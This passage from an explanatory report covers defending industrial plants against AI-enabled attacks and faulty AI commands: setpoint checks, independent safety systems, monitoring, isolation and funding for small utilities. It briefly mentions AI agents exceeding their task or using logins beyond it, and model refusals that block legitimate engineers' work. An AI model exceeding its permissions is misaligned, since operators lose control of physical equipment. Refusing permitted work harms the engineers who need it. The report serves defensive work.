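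With a secure protocol, a controller can verify a digital signature on each command and reject commands from an impostor. But the signature only identifies the sender, so if an AI system has permission to send commands, its mistaken commands will also have valid signatures.

### Giving AI data without control

In their December 2025 principles, CISA and ASD's ACSC first ask owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job instead of AI. For owners who do want AI, the agencies prefer a design in which the plant only sends data out, so that an intruder who took over the AI system could not use it to stop a pump.

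A data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction, can enforce this arrangement in hardware. But *CI Fortify* warns that a badly deployed diode can disrupt the plant, for instance by blocking replies that some equipment expects.

Owners who withhold write access also give up some of AI's benefits. Google's cooling system adjusted its equipment every five minutes, which a person could hardly do by hand all day. Owners who want this kind of saving have to allow some write access, and the agencies advise them to limit how far AI controls equipment without a person's involvement.

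### Checks between an AI system and a controller

Hoffman recommends checking an AI system's commands before they reach the controller. The checks should reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value can change and flag anything unusual. A person should approve any change that affects safety.

Suppose an AI system chooses the temperature setpoint for a heated vessel. The permitted range is 40 to 80 °C, the fastest permitted change is 1 °C a minute, and the process is at 60 °C.

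If the AI system proposes 95 °C, the check rejects it and the vessel stays at 60 °C. The check should also alert someone, because whatever caused that proposal could next cause the system to propose a wrong value within the allowed range.

If the system proposes 78 °C, the value passes. The check then raises the setpoint by one degree a minute, so the change takes 18 minutes:

(78 − 60) °C ÷ 1 °C per minute = 18 minutes

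An operator who notices the change after five minutes can stop it at 65 °C. But a vessel at 61 °C looks normal, so the display should show the proposed 78 °C from the start to let the operator know that a change has begun.

A temperature of 78 °C may be unsafe even within the permitted range, because that range describes only what the vessel can withstand. The batch inside might start to break down at 70 °C. The temperature might also be unsafe while the cooling pump is out for repair, or when combined with another setpoint, such as a high pressure, that is within its own range.

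A faulty sensor can defeat the range check. If the sensor reads 15 °C too low, the vessel is at 93 °C when the display shows 78 °C, and the AI system, the check and the operator all receive an acceptable reading.

The owner can set a narrower range for each product, and can also require a person's approval for anything outside the usual temperatures, say 55 to 70 °C. The proposed 78 °C would then wait for an engineer, who might know about the batch or the pump. Approval works only if requests are fairly rare, because an engineer asked to approve fifty changes a day will probably stop reading them.

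The speed limit can also cause harm if it applies to everything. Cooling the vessel from 80 to 40 °C at one degree a minute would take 40 minutes, which could be far too slow in an emergency. The limit should apply to the AI system's proposals but not to the operator's emergency controls or the safety system. The AI system should also not have permission to change the limits.

Someone also has to decide in advance what happens if the AI system fails halfway through a setpoint change. If its connection drops after nine minutes, when the setpoint has reached 69 °C, the controller could hold it there, continue to 78 °C or return to 60 °C. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask owners to plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system.

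### Protection that does not depend on the controller

An independent safety system with its own temperature sensor would catch the error that the faulty sensor hid. If it were set to shut off the steam at 85 °C, it would do so ten minutes into the change, when the operator's display showed only 70 °C.

In the earlier calculation for a steam-heated vessel, a separate, well-maintained safety system made an accident a hundred times less likely. No such figure exists for network separation or restrictions set by AI developers.

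Protection that needs no software, such as a relief valve, can also suit ordinary equipment. A mechanical cut-out could switch off a freezer's heating element at a safe temperature, whatever setpoint an intruder had entered. This might have prevented some of the losses in the French shops, though investigators would have to establish how each unit warmed up.

An owner can also store less of a dangerous chemical or move people away from it, as BP could have done by moving the trailers at Texas City.

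These measures have gaps too. A temperature cut-out will not detect that somebody has added the wrong ingredient. An automatic shutdown can leave customers without heat or water, so plants that provide essential services also need a way to recover.

### Monitoring

Only 18% of respondents to the SANS survey on AI threats were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack on industrial systems. Another 55% were somewhat confident, saying their general tools gave partial coverage. These figures reflect opinions, and most respondents may never have faced such an attack.

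In October 2026 the NSA advised owners of defence and national security systems to assume that intruders may already be on the network and to keep verifying every user, device and message, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. These checks could also reveal an AI agent using a login outside its task.

A plant should monitor its process as well as its network. The French blood banks saved their stock because an alarm detected the rising temperature. The alarm did not have to recognise an intruder, so it would also have detected a rise caused by a faulty compressor or a bad setpoint from an AI system. Such an alarm needs a sensor that does not depend on the controller and a person who will respond at any hour.

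Monitoring helps less with fast processes. If a machine can injure someone in two seconds, it will mostly help to explain the accident afterwards.

### Rehearsing isolation and manual operation

In *CI Fortify*, CISA (2026) asks owners of critical infrastructure to build the ability to keep providing service with their vital systems disconnected from every other network. CISA announced the guidance on 28 July, a day after the attacks on Minnesota's water systems, where several towns had kept water flowing by hand.

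An owner first identifies the customers who most need the service and the smallest set of systems that can deliver it. The owner then sets a target, such as a number of gallons of water a day, finds every connection to those systems, and builds in a way for staff to cut each one.

*CI Fortify* illustrates a gradual plan with a fictional electricity company. The company first stops remote workers from reaching the plant network, then stops staff in its own buildings from reaching it through other networks. If the threat grows, the company cuts every connection between the plant and the company's other systems. It then cuts the less important connections to other companies' control systems, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. Managers decide beforehand what would trigger each step, so nobody has to decide during an attack.

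The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one system alone can miss its dependence on the others. A control room might rely on the office network to check passwords, store backups or set its clocks. If a cloud-based AI system chooses the setpoints, isolation will disconnect it too. Staff should also keep a printed copy of the plan.

Isolation has its own risks. Software goes without security updates, and outside specialists can see less of what is happening. Staff have to carry files in on USB drives, which may be infected. Disconnecting a network also doesn't undo changes an intruder has already made, so staff need clean copies of their controller programs and practice in restoring them.

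Full isolation isn't practical everywhere. A utility with pumping stations spread across a county may depend on a telephone company's network to run them. *CI Fortify* recommends strong encryption for those links and, where isolation is impossible, the ability to rebuild vital systems quickly.

A plant that can disconnect itself still needs enough people to run it manually. Few respondents to the separate SANS survey on manual operation were sure they could manage for more than two days. An owner would learn much more from a full-weekend rehearsal than from a survey answer.

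### How binding is the official guidance?

Most of this guidance is voluntary. The December 2025 AI principles impose no requirements, and *CI Fortify* says its "must" statements are best practice. CISA and ASD's ACSC also point out that most international technical standards for AI cover office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that industrial plants need.

On 21 September 2026, NIST released a draft fourth revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), which would replace the 2023 version. NIST accepted comments until 30 November. The draft's introduction now also covers building automation, water, food and agriculture, and freight rail, and the draft expands the advice on monitoring and on keeping lists of equipment. In its announcement, NIST did not list AI among the main changes.

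On 6 October the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, called on CISA to set mandatory security requirements for OT in federal civilian agencies' buildings. The requirements would not bind private companies or local utilities, but the coalition expects them to influence both. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told Infosecurity Magazine that the proposal lacked remediation, which means fixing the weaknesses that an inventory reveals.

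In The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), John Strand, who owns a security testing company, objects that such recommendations are good advice, but owners needed them 15 or 20 years ago. He says many old systems are hard to replace, and some cannot even be isolated without serious operational problems.

US guidance from April 2026 partly accepts this point and recommends closer monitoring and stricter access controls where old equipment cannot support modern security. Strand's objection is also a reason to favour physical protection, since an owner can often add a relief valve or a separate cut-out without altering a 30-year-old controller.

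### What AI developers can do

AI developers can withhold their most capable models from the public. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said that one model was "judged too dangerous to release publicly". Its developer instead shared it with roughly 50 large companies so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did, according to *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026).

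This gives some defenders a bigger head start than others. A waterworks with two employees is unlikely to be among the 50 companies, but it may benefit if one of them fixes a product it uses and somebody at the waterworks installs the fix.

Developers also train public models to refuse dangerous cyber requests, and they ban users who misuse the models. These measures probably stop some people and slow others. But they did not stop the intruder in Mexico, and a developer can't ban someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Strict refusals can also hinder a plant's own engineers, who may ask the same questions as an attacker.

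Refusals don't prevent an installed AI system from choosing a bad setpoint, because nobody has made a malicious request. Developers can restrict the permissions of agents that might exceed their task and build quick ways to stop them. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, US agencies recommended both measures in voluntary practices published in October 2026, which also count unauthorised manipulation of actuators as an incident.

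Developers can reduce the number of dangerous commands an AI system sends, but they cannot protect a plant that receives one. The French attacks apparently did not need AI, so even perfect restrictions on AI systems might not have prevented any of the food losses.

### Who should pay for small utilities?

The security company Tenable told Help Net Security that small utilities usually have no dedicated OT security staff and little money for better defences (*Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities*). There is broad agreement that they need help, but not on who should pay for it.

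The OT coalition's November 2026 report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic security, AI-enabled defences and resilience, including better funding for operators with few resources. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and the security field. Some of the coalition's members sell OT security and could gain from the spending it recommends.

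In March 2026 Congress was renewing a federal grant programme for state and local cyber security, but without new money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Cyber Grants for States Are Authorized but Unfunded, Officials Say* (2026). Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington policy organisation, wanted $2 billion for the programme over three to four years.

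Representatives Don Bacon, a Republican, and James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, have argued for restoring the capabilities of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that helps small operators. CISA had about 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*. Rebuilding the agency would give small utilities advice and shared warnings, but not necessarily money for new equipment.

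In August 2026, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Treasury to confirm that developing security software for industrial systems counts as research for tax purposes, according to FedScoop's *Tom Cotton prods Treasury for tax code tweaks to modernize OT*. He also wanted clearer and more favourable tax treatment for companies that sell monitoring services to public utilities. The tax benefit would go mainly to suppliers, so a town's waterworks would save money only if its suppliers lowered their prices.

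In March 2026, New York became the first state to set detailed minimum cyber security rules for water systems. The rules vary with the size of the system, and the state helps utilities meet them with a grant fund and technical assistance from full-time civil servants. Without that help, a small utility might have to choose between meeting the rules and repairing its pipes.

Technology companies have mostly asked governments to pay. In the summer of 2026, more than 100 companies signed an open letter organised by OpenAI that called for public funding to protect hospitals, water utilities and other infrastructure. The letter also asked AI developers for funding, training and access to their models, but the signatories made no financial commitments in it, according to IANS Research's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026).

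Seemant Sehgal of the security company BreachLock saw a conflict of interest, because some signatories would be paid to supply the defences and some build the models that make attacks easier. In Global Security Mag's *100+ companies call for collective AI cyber defense actions*, he asks whether utilities would get money to spend as they need or subsidised access to particular products. A subsidy for AI security software would not pay for an engineer to spend a few days taking a small waterworks' controllers off the internet, or for a separate high-level switch for its tank, though these might be its most useful purchases.
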